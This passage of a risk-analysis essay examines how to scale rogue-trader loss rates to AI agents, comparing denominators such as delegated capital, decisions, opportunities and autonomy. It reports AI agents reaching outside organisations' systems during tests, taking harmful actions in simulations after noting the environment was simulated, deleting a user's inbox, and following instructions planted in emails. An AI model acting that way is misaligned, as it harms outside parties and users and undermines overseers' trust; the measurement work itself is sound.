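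Na, Couto Miranda and colleagues (2005), in *Data Scaling for Operational Risk Modelling*, estimated such exponents with gross income as the exposure. They used internal data from six business units of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and external data for eight lines of business at other banks. For each unit or line, they calculated the average number of losses per week, the average size of a loss and the average total loss per week, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms.

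| Data | Exponent for number of losses | Exponent for size of a loss | Exponent for total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| External, eight business lines | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Internal, six business units | 0.43 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| Combined | 0.77 | 0.29 | 1.06 |

In each row the first two exponents add up to the last one, because the average total loss is the average number of losses multiplied by their average size. The total rises roughly in proportion to income in all three rows. In the external data, businesses with more income have more losses of about the same size. Inside ABN AMRO, more of the growth in the fitted lines comes from larger losses, although with only six units neither the frequency exponent nor the severity exponent differs significantly from zero. Na and colleagues conclude that total losses follow a power law, as does frequency in the external and combined data, but that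 severity does not.

These estimates are too imprecise to show whether frequency is proportional to exposure. The combined exponent of 0.77 has a standard error of 0.15, which with 14 data points gives a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 1.10. That interval includes both proportionality (an exponent of 1) and the square-root rule (0.5). Across it, a hundredfold increase in exposure would multiply the number of events by anything from 8 to 157.

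According to Ganegoda and Evans, Shih and colleagues found that firm size explained only about 5% of the variation in loss severity. The relation could still be strong among the largest losses, which matter most here, even if it is weak on average. Cope and Labbi tested for this in *Operational loss scaling by exposure indicators* using quantile regression, which fits separate lines for small, typical and extreme losses. They also allowed for differences between regions, which, judging by the 2008 data, could otherwise distort the result.

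The exponent has its largest effect when an analyst moves from banks to small agents. Suppose we know the event rate for a trader with a limit of €125 million and apply it to an agent that may spend €10,000, or 12,500 times less. The agent should produce 12,500 times fewer events if *β* is 1, but only about 112 times fewer if *β* is 0.5. A fleet of 12,500 such agents has the same total authority as the trader, but with *β* at 0.5 it would produce about 112 times as many events. Adding up the fleet's capital and applying one rate to the sum would miss this increase.

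These studies compare whole firms or business units, not individual traders with different limits. Firms and units with more income usually also have more staff and transactions. The studies' exponents are therefore weak evidence of how losses change when a company raises one agent's spending authority from €10,000 to €100,000 and changes nothing else.

### Spending authority, accounts and credentials

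The natural counterpart of a trader's limit is the amount that an agent may spend without asking anyone. An estimate in euros should state whether this limit applies per transaction or per day, and whether refunds and sales offset purchases. An agent that may pay up to €1,000 at a time, with no daily cap, can spend €1.44 million in a day at one payment a minute. A cap on the net balance at midnight would not limit its total spending if it bought and sold all day, a weakness that the Commission bancaire identified at Kerviel's desk.

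Account access is a broader measure that covers the money in every account the agent can operate, plus any attached credit, whatever its instructions permit. If an agent is told to spend no more than €500 but has a company card with a €50,000 credit line, its authority is €500 and its account access is €50,000. The €500 limit holds only if the agent follows its instructions, which an estimate of rogue behaviour cannot assume.

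Credentials such as passwords and access keys may extend an agent's reach further by letting it change a payment limit, open another account or act in an employee's name. Kerviel had similar access, since traders on the desk could create, modify and delete trades in the bank's computer system. The Commission bancaire found that these rights had made the fictitious trades possible. A company can list an agent's credentials in advance and add up the money they give access to. This total is a better denominator than the nominal limit, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the list.

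*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes an even broader measure of exposure for insurers. They have traditionally based prices on revenue. Rather than rely on revenue alone, Zhu would have them record how many transactions an agent makes, how independently it acts and what it has permission to do. These permissions include making payments, writing to outsiders, changing software in use, deciding on applications and controlling machinery. Like the schemes of Trout and colleagues and *Insuring Every Action*, this is a proposal for setting prices, and the market has yet to agree on one. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuarial consultant at the insurer Amerisure, describes the pricing of this risk as unsettled.

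The sum insured is another possible denominator. The Delegation Risk Framework quotes a premium rate for insurance against dishonest employees, which is a price per unit of capital insured. However much a rogue trader loses, the insurer never pays more than the sum insured, and the employer bears the rest. A policy for €125 million would have covered at most 2.6% of Kerviel's loss. Multiplying the premium rate by an agent's spending limit therefore gives the price of covering losses up to that limit, including the insurer's costs and profit. It does not give the company's expected loss if the agent can spend more than the limit.

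### Why capital suits severity better than frequency

The capital within an agent's reach puts a ceiling on the direct financial loss from a single event. Below the ceiling, the loss can be split into two parts:

financial loss = capital committed × share of it lost

Closing Kerviel's €49 billion position lost €6.4 billion, or 13% of it. The final loss was lower because Kerviel had made €1.5 billion on earlier hidden trades. A payment to a fraudster can lose the entire amount. Before deploying an agent, a company can examine both how much money the agent could lose and what share of it a failure would be likely to lose. It can lower the maximum possible loss by taking money out of the account.

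There is less reason to think that a larger limit makes an agent go rogue more often. Iguchi began by hiding a loss of $200,000, which a trader with quite modest authority could run up. An agent that misreads an instruction to pay a supplier will presumably misread it just as often with €1,000 in the account as with €1 million. Attacks are the one important exception. They may well become more frequent as capital rises, because a criminal who plants malicious instructions for agents to read has more to gain from an agent that can pay out €1 million.

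In the bank data of Na and colleagues, a business unit's income predicts the number of losses better than their size. This seems to link delegated capital to frequency more than to severity, but a unit's income doesn't measure one person's authority. A unit with ten times the income may have ten times as many employees with the same limits, and it would then have more losses of the same size. The pattern is therefore consistent with frequency depending on the number of people and transactions, and severity on how much each person can commit.

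The 2008 exercise offers some support for a link between firm size and large losses. Banks that used their own models were generally larger and more complex than the others. Per €1 billion of assets, the median bank in this group had slightly fewer losses of €20,000 or more (0.77 a year compared with 0.86) but twice as many of €1 million or more (0.018 compared with 0.009). The Basel Committee suggests that better record-keeping may explain part of the difference. This is not fully convincing, because poor records are more likely to omit small losses than large ones. However, differences in the banks' lines of business could also produce the result.

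An analyst should avoid making both frequency and severity proportional to capital. Doubling the capital would then double both the number of events and the size of each, so the expected loss would quadruple. The exponent for total loss would be 2, whereas Na and colleagues found 1.06 with a standard error of 0.15. If the estimate uses capital for severity, frequency should depend on something else, such as running time or the number of decisions. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate expected loss per euro directly, without splitting it into frequency and severity.

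The capital at risk also has to be counted per event. If a company gives 1,000 agents €10,000 each in separate accounts, it has delegated €10 million, but one agent acting alone can lose only €10,000. A single event could lose the full €10 million only if it reached every account, for example through a shared password or, as insurers fear, a fault in a model that all the agents use.

### Agents that hold no money

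If losses are proportional to delegated capital, an agent with no capital has an expected loss of zero. This is wrong for many of the agents that companies now use, because they can do damage without any money. Li recounts how OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read email and run commands on its user's computer, used its access to the mailbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta, to delete her inbox.

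Li also describes hypothetical incidents that an insurer might have to cover. In one, an agent leaks its login credentials while using an outside service and exposes internal documents. In another, an agent writing for an insurance claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. The second agent has no account to draw on, but it can still commit its employer to pay. Li notes that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner, so the power to make promises can be a form of delegated capital even where nobody has set a spending limit.

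Losses of this kind can be added to a severity estimate, since a company can estimate the cost of restoring a mailbox or notifying customers of a leak. But that cost depends on the records and systems the agent can reach, not on its budget. A coding agent with no budget and permission to delete the customer database may pose a greater risk to a company than a purchasing agent with €10,000 to spend, yet an estimate scaled by delegated capital would rank the coding agent lower.

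Rogue trading cases provide no rate that could be carried over to AI agents without a budget, because rogue traders are by definition people who could commit a firm's money. For such agents, an analyst needs a denominator that counts their actions or their opportunities to do harm, whether or not money changes hands.

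## Losses per decision and per opportunity

An agent without a budget still sends messages, changes records and calls other programs, and an analyst can count any of these. The table lists two candidate units from trading and three from AI.

| Unit | What counts as one | How the count can change while the work stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order | An instruction to buy or sell | A trader splits one large order into 50 small ones |
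| Trade | A completed purchase or sale | Several sellers each fill part of one order |
| Tool call | One use of an outside program by an agent | An agent deletes 1,000 records in one call or in 1,000 calls |
| Model response | One output from the model | A developer has the agent work in shorter steps |
| Run | One attempt at one task, from start to stop | A developer divides a long task into two |

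A trader's order is most comparable to the tool call an agent uses to place an order. An agent's other calls mostly search, compare prices or check a balance, which traders do by looking at a screen, leaving no record. Dividing human cases by orders and multiplying that rate by all of an agent's tool calls would therefore count the agent's reading as trading.

The choice between calls and runs as the denominator also changes how much weight each task has. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested agents on everyday computer tasks that take from 7 to 649 calls, with a median of 27. A rate per run weights every task equally, while a rate per call gives the longest task 93 times the exposure of the shortest.

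### One choice, thousands of trades

A rate per decision is easiest to interpret when each decision is an independent chance for something to go wrong. Decisions in a rogue trading scheme are not independent, because a trader chooses once to hide a loss and the false entries that follow mostly carry out that choice. Adoboli's fictitious trades, late entries and explanations to colleagues all helped keep one scheme going.

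Suppose that the rogue trader in the invented example, the only one in 250 million decisions, made 5,000 false entries. Counting each entry as an event raises the human rate to one in 50,000 decisions. At that rate, an agent that makes 2.5 million decisions a year would have 50 events a year. This figure is correct if "event" means a false entry, because one scheme of 5,000 entries per 100 agent-years averages 50 entries per agent-year. But if the analyst then assigns a severity of $1 billion to each event, the expected loss comes out 5,000 times too high.

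Treating the entries as independent also makes the estimate look far more certain than it is. The 95% interval for 5,000 independent events would extend only about 3% either side of the rate, whereas the interval for a single event runs from 0.025 to 5.6 events, with an upper limit about 220 times the lower one.

A correct average can still mislead when harmful outputs cluster. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, so the expected number is one a day. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. If harmful outputs come in bursts of 1,000, the average is still one a day, but a burst begins on only about one day in 1,000.

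Evidence suggests that decisions within an agent's run also depend on each other. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had reached outside systems during tests that had internet access by mistake. In a follow-up that September, it traced one run of about 1,880 actions. The model had settled on its approach by about action 70, so about 96% of its actions came afterward. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with a reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

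It is less clear whether an agent that has gone wrong gets new chances to stop. Another model in these tests did stop by itself, but when Anthropic replayed that run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, only 0.35% of such runs would still be going after 1,000 more actions. If the decisions were perfectly correlated, a run that did not stop within the first ten actions never would, and 94.5% would still be going. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. This affects severity because longer episodes can do more damage.

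Given this dependence, it is better to count an episode once, when it begins, and use the later decisions to estimate the size of the loss. The denominator should then be the number of occasions on which a new episode could begin. This is roughly the number of runs for agents without memory, and the number of whole chains of runs for agents that share notes or an account.

### Why a mile works for cars

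Comparisons between human and machine drivers avoid most of these problems, because a mile of city street is nearly the same exposure for both. A driverless car meets the same junctions, cyclists and speed limits as a human driver, and it can't cover the mile a thousand times faster. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared the two in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Over about 50 million miles, its driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

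Companies running automated cars had to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, whereas people fail to report around half of all crashes. IIHS researchers examined 736 public-road crashes from several companies, all with the automation engaged, and judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of them. Waymo's cars in driverless operation accounted for 64 of the crashes that people would have reported, or about 1.3 per million miles, which implies a human rate of about 4. If the same 22% applied to those cars alone, their count including the crashes people wouldn't report would be about 290, or 5.8 per million miles. They would then have looked more dangerous than human drivers, even with a perfect denominator.

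Crash risk per mile also depends on where the miles are driven. In Waymo's figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reweights the human rate to match the areas where its cars drive most. After this adjustment, the human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars had 0.67, or 82% fewer. Waymo has an interest in the result, but IIHS found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81%, in its smaller sample.

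Doing the same for agents would require a human rate for each kind of decision, reweighted to the agent's mix of work. The two cases of billion-dollar losses at the twelve banks cannot provide those rates. Decisions also vary far more than streets do, since one tool call may look up a date and the next may delete a database. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) draws the general lesson from driving that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures, and evaluators cannot simply add it afterwards as a correction.

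### One set of incidents, four rates

The tests with accidental internet access show how far apart the possible rates can be. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents across six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. In August it discovered a set of runs that the July search had missed, which included a fourth incident consisting of one run.

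Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

| Count | Denominator | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
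| 3 incidents | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 47,002 | Separate incidents in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic believed could reach the internet |
| 6 runs | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,501 | Runs of those tests that reached an outside organisation's systems |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million flagged transcripts | 1 in 2.3 million | Incidents among transcripts with some sign of internet access |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million | Incidents in everything Anthropic searched |

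The highest and lowest incident rates differ by a factor of about 2,600, although the numerator changes only from three to four. The wider search included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and logs of subagents (agents that work for another agent). Adding another 481 million transcripts of harmless work would halve the lowest rate without any change in the models. The units also differ, because a run that uses subagents can produce several transcripts.

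The rate of 1 in 120 million is useful for judging whether Anthropic's records contain many more such cases. It would badly mislead a company planning 100,000 cybersecurity tests with the same set-up, which would expect 0.0008 incidents at that rate but about two at the July rate.

The choice between incidents and runs has a much smaller effect. Incidents are better for estimating how many organisations suffer harm. Four of the six runs were against the same organisation and are not independent, so the six provide less information than six unrelated runs would. With only three incidents, the 95% Poisson interval is wide, from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. The true uncertainty is probably wider, since the same outside partner built all the tests involved.

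None of the four rates isolates how the models behave once a test has the fault. We can separate this from the frequency of the fault:

incidents per run = share of runs with the fault × incidents per run with the fault

The share of runs with the fault depends on how carefully people set up and check the tests, and a single repair can reduce it to zero. The number of incidents per run with the fault depends much more on the model, so it carries over better to other settings. The most useful denominator would therefore be the number of runs with the fault.

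The July denominator comes closest to a count of opportunities, because Anthropic selected runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained access. However, the search missed some runs that did have access, and a belief that access was possible is weaker evidence than a record of an open connection. The rate depends heavily on how many runs had the fault, and that count is missing. Using invented totals, the seven runs in the four incidents would be 0.07% of 10,000 runs with the fault, but 7% of 100.

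Simulation can estimate how often models act harmfully when the fault is present. Anthropic built a faulty test whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models from the real incidents, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. These rates are too high for an average faulty run, because in most tests a model can succeed without leaving the permitted systems. Anthropic also doubts how well the newer models' results generalise, since those models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

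### Counting only the opportunities

The number of runs with the fault is one way to count opportunities, which are occasions when harm was possible, whether or not any followed. A rate per opportunity leaves out decisions that could do no damage, such as reading a price, so an agent can't appear safer by doing more harmless work. What counts as an opportunity depends on the harm in question. For some purposes, an analyst might count only irreversible actions.

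Lia and Dipta's experiment shows how this correction changes measured rates. They used 618 tasks in nine simulated apps, including email, payments and shopping, and planted up to four kinds of trouble in each task. One kind was a message in which someone other than the user asks for a change to the task. For example, the user asks the agent to set a particular password for a payment app, and an acquaintance emails to suggest a different one. The agent fails if it follows the acquaintance's suggestion. Lia and Dipta also recorded whether the text of the message reached the agent, so they could compute the failure rate in two ways.

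| Model | Message reached the agent | Failure rate, all runs | Failure rate, runs the message reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 54% | 26% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 19% | 20% |
| Average of 16 models | 77% | 37% | 46% |

The Qwen model failed in 26% of all runs but in 41% of those in which it saw the message. Nearly half of its runs presented no such temptation, because it never found the message. The two rates fit together as follows:

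rate over all runs = share reached × rate if reached + share not reached × rate if not reached

Runs in which the agent saw the message contribute 54% × 41%, or 22 percentage points. The other 4 points come from runs in which the agent made the same kind of mistake without seeing the message, for example by paying the wrong person.

The choice of denominator also changes the ranking. Over all runs, Claude Fable 5.1 looks worse than the Qwen model (36% compared with 26%), but among runs in which the model found the message, it does slightly better (37% compared with 41%). Across the 16 models, those that completed more tasks when nothing was planted also found the message more often (correlation 0.97), so a weak agent can seem safe because it misses the message.

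A company that will use the same agent on similar tasks should use the rate over all runs, since an agent that reads more messages runs into more trouble. If the agent will work elsewhere, the company needs the rate per opportunity, which it can multiply by the number of opportunities there. Some caution is necessary because Lia and Dipta did not choose at random which runs the message reached. An agent that read it may have been working more thoroughly in other ways, which could also affect how it responded.

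The size of the correction depends on the kind of problem. Lia and Dipta also planted instructions in records that the agent had to read, such as a note asking it to send money to a stranger. Agents followed these instructions in 10.2% of all runs on average and in 19.5% of the runs where the text reached them, so the correction nearly doubled the rate. The rate for an error message that left the agent unsure whether a payment had gone through needed no correction, because the message always reached the agent.

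### Which traders had the opportunity

Most bank traders have little chance to hide a large loss, because someone else confirms their trades and moves the money. The obvious group with an opportunity is traders who can both book their own trades (enter them in the firm's records) and settle them (arrange the exchange of cash and securities). Leeson ran both trading and settlement at Barings' Singapore office, so he controlled the records that should have exposed the losses.

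This definition fits the two cases at the twelve banks badly. Kerviel and Adoboli could both book fictitious trades, but colleagues at each bank processed and checked their trades. Neither case belongs in the numerator if an opportunity means being able to book and settle a trade alone, but both do if it means being able to enter a trade that nobody confirms for some time. An analyst has to choose the definition before looking at the cases and apply it to both the numerator and the denominator.

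Nobody appears to have published a count of traders under either definition, but hypothetical figures show how one would change the estimate. If half of the sales, trading and research staff trade, the two cases occurred in about 370,000 trader-years, a rate of 5.4 per million trader-years. If only one trader in ten could enter trades without prompt confirmation, 37,000 of those trader-years involved an opportunity, and the rate among them is 54 per million, or one in 18,500.

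Now suppose that a company runs agents for 1,000 agent-years and that half of them can both make payments and edit the records of those payments. The plain rate gives 0.0054 expected events, and the rate per opportunity gives 500 × 54 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.027. The estimate rises fivefold because agents have the opportunity five times as often as traders do. In general:

estimate by opportunity = plain estimate × (share of agents with the opportunity ÷ share of traders with it)

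The plain estimate therefore assumes that the two shares are equal. If the company takes away the agents' right to edit payment records, the estimate for this kind of scheme falls to zero, however many payments the agents make. This is the main advantage over an estimate based on a rate per decision, which would stay the same.

The main weakness of counting opportunities is that people often recognise one only after someone has used it. A count based on UBS's reassuring review of 2008 would have included few of its traders, and perhaps not Adoboli. Anthropic did not know that its tests had internet access until it checked. A count of known opportunities leaves out any route that nobody has thought of, which may matter more for agents because they can try many routes quickly. An analyst can partly allow for these omissions by keeping the plain rate as a second estimate.

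### From test queries to deployment

Rare failures may not appear in a test, so several researchers have tried to predict them from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the query, a single request to a model, as the unit. The method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a harmless answer once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful one.

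The method begins by estimating this probability, *p*, for each test query, either from many repeated answers or from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. It then converts each *p* into a score, *s* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the riskiest queries, the share with a score above *s* follows a simple pattern:

log(share of queries with a score above *s*) = *a* · *s* + *b*

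Jones and colleagues fit the constants *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. For a deployment of *n* queries, they set the share to 1/*n*, solve for *s* and convert *s* back into a probability. The result is a forecast for the worst query the deployment is likely to include. A test of 1,000 queries can produce a forecast for a deployment of 90,000.

The main tests used queries asking Claude models from 2024 for instructions for making dangerous substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test queries.

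The worst query isn't the only one that matters, because many small probabilities can add up. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This formula lets each query have its own probability, which improves on multiplying a single average rate by exposure. It still treats the answers as independent once those probabilities are known. That assumption is reasonable for separate requests from different users, but not for successive steps of an agent that has already committed to a plan. For that agent, *p* should be the probability that a whole run goes wrong. Estimating it would require many repeated runs of the same task, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

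Deployment can also go far beyond the range that Jones and colleagues tested. A billion queries is six orders of magnitude more than a test of 1,000. They believe the same line would extend that far, but they checked it over only about three orders of magnitude. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same mix, so their results do not show how accurate the forecasts remain when users' requests change.

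Angell and colleagues show how much the mix can matter. They had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. To measure very small probabilities, they altered each model to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer to correct for this. The method matched the results of plain repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

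Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 9 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the riskiest rewording, which asked how xenophobic beliefs "can be most potently spread", the chance was 19%, about 200,000 times higher. Angell and colleagues tested small open models on single questions, so larger models and agents may be either more or less sensitive to wording.

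Suppose a million users make this request. If all of them use the original wording, we would expect about one harmful answer. If only 1% use the riskier wording, we would expect about 1,900. The rate per query is then about 2,000 times higher, even though the model and the number of queries are the same. A test set with only the original wording would not reveal this increase.

The problem is manageable if the test includes a representative range of wordings. Angell and colleagues estimated the risks of a random 30% of the reworded requests, and from those estimates they predicted well how likely the other 70% were to include a very risky one.

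For agents, the mix includes both the user's request and everything they read while they work. In Lia and Dipta's tests, instructions planted in emails caused agents to fail 3.6% of the tasks they could otherwise complete, while instructions planted in text messages caused them to fail 24.3%. The two groups had different tasks, so the message channel may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a failure rate measured mainly on email may not hold once the agent also handles texts.

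A company can reduce this problem by estimating a separate rate for each kind of opportunity and weighting the rates by its own logs:

expected events = sum over all kinds of (number of opportunities × events per opportunity)

Waymo does essentially this when it reweights the human crash rate to the streets its cars use. If a company's agent starts to handle twice as many text messages, the company can update the number of opportunities without repeating every test. It needs new tests only when the model changes or the agent faces a new kind of opportunity.

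## Losses per degree of autonomy

A company may run two agents that pay the same invoices from the same budget. One waits for an employee to approve each payment, while the other pays immediately and sends a summary at the end of the month. Dividing losses by hours, euros or payments makes the two look equally exposed, but only the second could build up a hidden loss for weeks.

Autonomy is how far an agent can act without a human approving or reviewing the action. It is an attractive denominator because rogue trading requires room to act unchecked, which Leeson, Iguchi and the other famous rogue traders had. However, most published measures of autonomy are scales of levels, and a rate cannot be divided by a level.

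### Why level 4 is not twice level 2

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role the user keeps. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, at level 3 a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, at level 4 an approver, and at level 5 an observer.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4. A T0 agent can only read or suggest. At T2 a person approves every material action, and at T3 the agent asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4 nobody approves actions as they happen, but software blocks any action outside set limits.

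Both scales rank agents but don't measure the distance between levels. Similarly, a runner who finishes fourth in a race hasn't necessarily taken twice as long as the runner who finishes second.

An example shows what goes wrong. Suppose there is one rogue event per 10,000 trader-years, and that on a five-level autonomy scale, a trader is at the second-lowest level and an agent at the second-highest. An analyst who assumes that risk is proportional to the level number multiplies the human rate by the agent's level number and divides by the trader's.

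| Numbers given to the five levels | Trader | Agent | Expected events per 10,000 agent-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

All four rows keep the levels in the same order, so the scale gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Numbering the levels from 0, as Hsu and colleagues do, instead of from 1, as Feng and colleagues do, raises the estimate by half. If the trader were on the lowest level of a scale that starts at 0, the analyst would have to divide by zero.

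The autonomy levels may not even be in order of risk. Hsu and colleagues point out that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on a person to step in, because people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged.

Kerviel does not fit any of Hsu and colleagues' tiers. As at T4, nobody approved his trades in advance, but no software blocked a position 392 times the desk's limit. The closest match is U, for "unprofiled", an unnumbered status for agents whose limits or fallback nobody has specified.

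### Quantities that can replace the levels

An analyst can instead divide losses by a countable quantity. Four such quantities capture part of what the autonomy scales describe, and a bank could estimate each one for its traders from its own records.

| Quantity | Estimate for a trader | Estimate for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hours without review | Hours worked, minus hours when a supervisor was following the trades | Running time, minus time when a person was watching or the agent was waiting for a reply |
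| Unreviewed actions | Trades and corrections that nobody outside the desk confirmed within a day | Tool calls that took effect before anyone checked them |
| Time between checks | Gaps between confirmations, reconciliations or periods of compulsory leave | Gaps between approvals, interruptions or audits |
| Irreversible actions | Payments released, and trades that are past the time limit for cancelling | Payments, messages to outsiders and deletions without a backup |

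The definition of a check has to be the same for traders and agents. Kerviel's manager compared the desk's net position with its limit, which would count as reviewing the hidden bets under a loose definition. A stricter definition counts only checks that could have exposed the scheme, such as asking the other party to confirm a fictitious trade.

Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes and treat a trade the bank can still cancel as partially reversible, but a released payment as irreversible. A trader can usually undo a completed purchase by selling, but only at the new market price. For the rogue-trader comparison, it makes sense to count a trade as irreversible once the bank can no longer cancel it without taking the loss.

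Hours and actions can be added up across a fleet. The time between checks cannot, so it needs a different place in the calculation. The earlier model of a growing hazard provides one, if each check acts as a fresh start. With *a* and *T* as before and *τ* as the time between checks, the number of runs is *T*/*τ*, and the formula becomes:

expected events = *a* · *T* · *τ* / 2

Doubling the time between checks then doubles the number of events for the same running time. If the hazard is constant, the interval has no effect on how often schemes begin, but it still affects how long they last. Suppose a scheme starts at a random moment and each check catches it with probability *q*:

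average time to detection = *τ* · (1/*q* − 1/2)

At Iguchi's average loss of $400,000 per working day, a daily check that always works would catch the scheme after half a day on average, with losses of $200,000. A daily check with a one-in-ten chance of catching the scheme each time would take 9.5 days on average, with losses of $3.8 million. This is about as good as a perfect check every 21 working days, which would allow average losses of $4.2 million.

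The formula assumes that a scheme missed today has another, independent chance of being caught tomorrow. Checking Kerviel's net position more often would not have helped, because his fictitious trades defeated that check every time.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates several of these quantities for agents, using two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A Claude model read each call with its context and judged whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone. The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions and time each turn. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

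| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median turn in Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Up from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Tool calls with a human apparently involved | 73% |
| Tool calls that were apparently irreversible | 0.8% |
| Sessions in which Claude Code users approved all actions automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% for users with about 750 sessions |

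Turn length is an imperfect measure of unsupervised time. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and the user may be watching throughout. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, even though they approved more actions automatically. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the work instead of approving each step, but acknowledges that they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

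The 73% is an upper bound on human involvement if only the model's errors are considered. In manual checks, the model was nearly always right when it reported no human, but it sometimes reported one when there was none. The true figure could still be higher than 73%, because customers may review an agent's work in systems that Anthropic cannot see. The study also could not separate real work from tests, and it covers only one company's models. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. A fleet of payment agents would presumably have a far higher share of irreversible actions than 0.8%.

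The most useful figure for a rogue-trader estimate would be the share of calls that were both irreversible and free of human involvement, but the study does not report it. About 8,000 calls in the sample were irreversible and about 270,000 had no apparent human involvement, so anywhere from zero to about 8,000 calls could be both. If the two properties were independent, the overlap would be about 2,200, but independence is doubtful because people were involved less often in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%).

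The risk estimate for the invented agent from the first section depends heavily on which actions are counted. The agent makes 2.5 million decisions a year. Applying the study's shares, 27% of these (675,000) would have no human involved and 0.8% (20,000) would be irreversible. Suppose that 10% of the invented trader's 25,000 decisions go unreviewed and 80% are irreversible. The agent then has 270 times the trader's exposure in unreviewed actions but the same exposure in irreversible ones. The human rate of one event per 10,000 trader-years becomes one event per 37 agent-years if scaled by unreviewed actions, or one per 10,000 agent-years if scaled by irreversible ones.

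### Newer figures

Later studies of Claude Code also find mostly short turns with a long tail. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of sessions by real users, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* puts the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes, but this includes idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software checks to finish.

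Counting actions avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that each user instruction led to about ten actions on average. The average was over 100 in about 2% of sessions and over 500 in about one in 2,300.

Turn length also does not account for agents that run in parallel. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, adds up the running time of all the agents each person starts. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours a day, but employees at the 99th percentile ran it for about 71 hours a day. Even if someone in that group watched one agent at a time for eight hours a day, at least 63 of the 71 hours would go unwatched.

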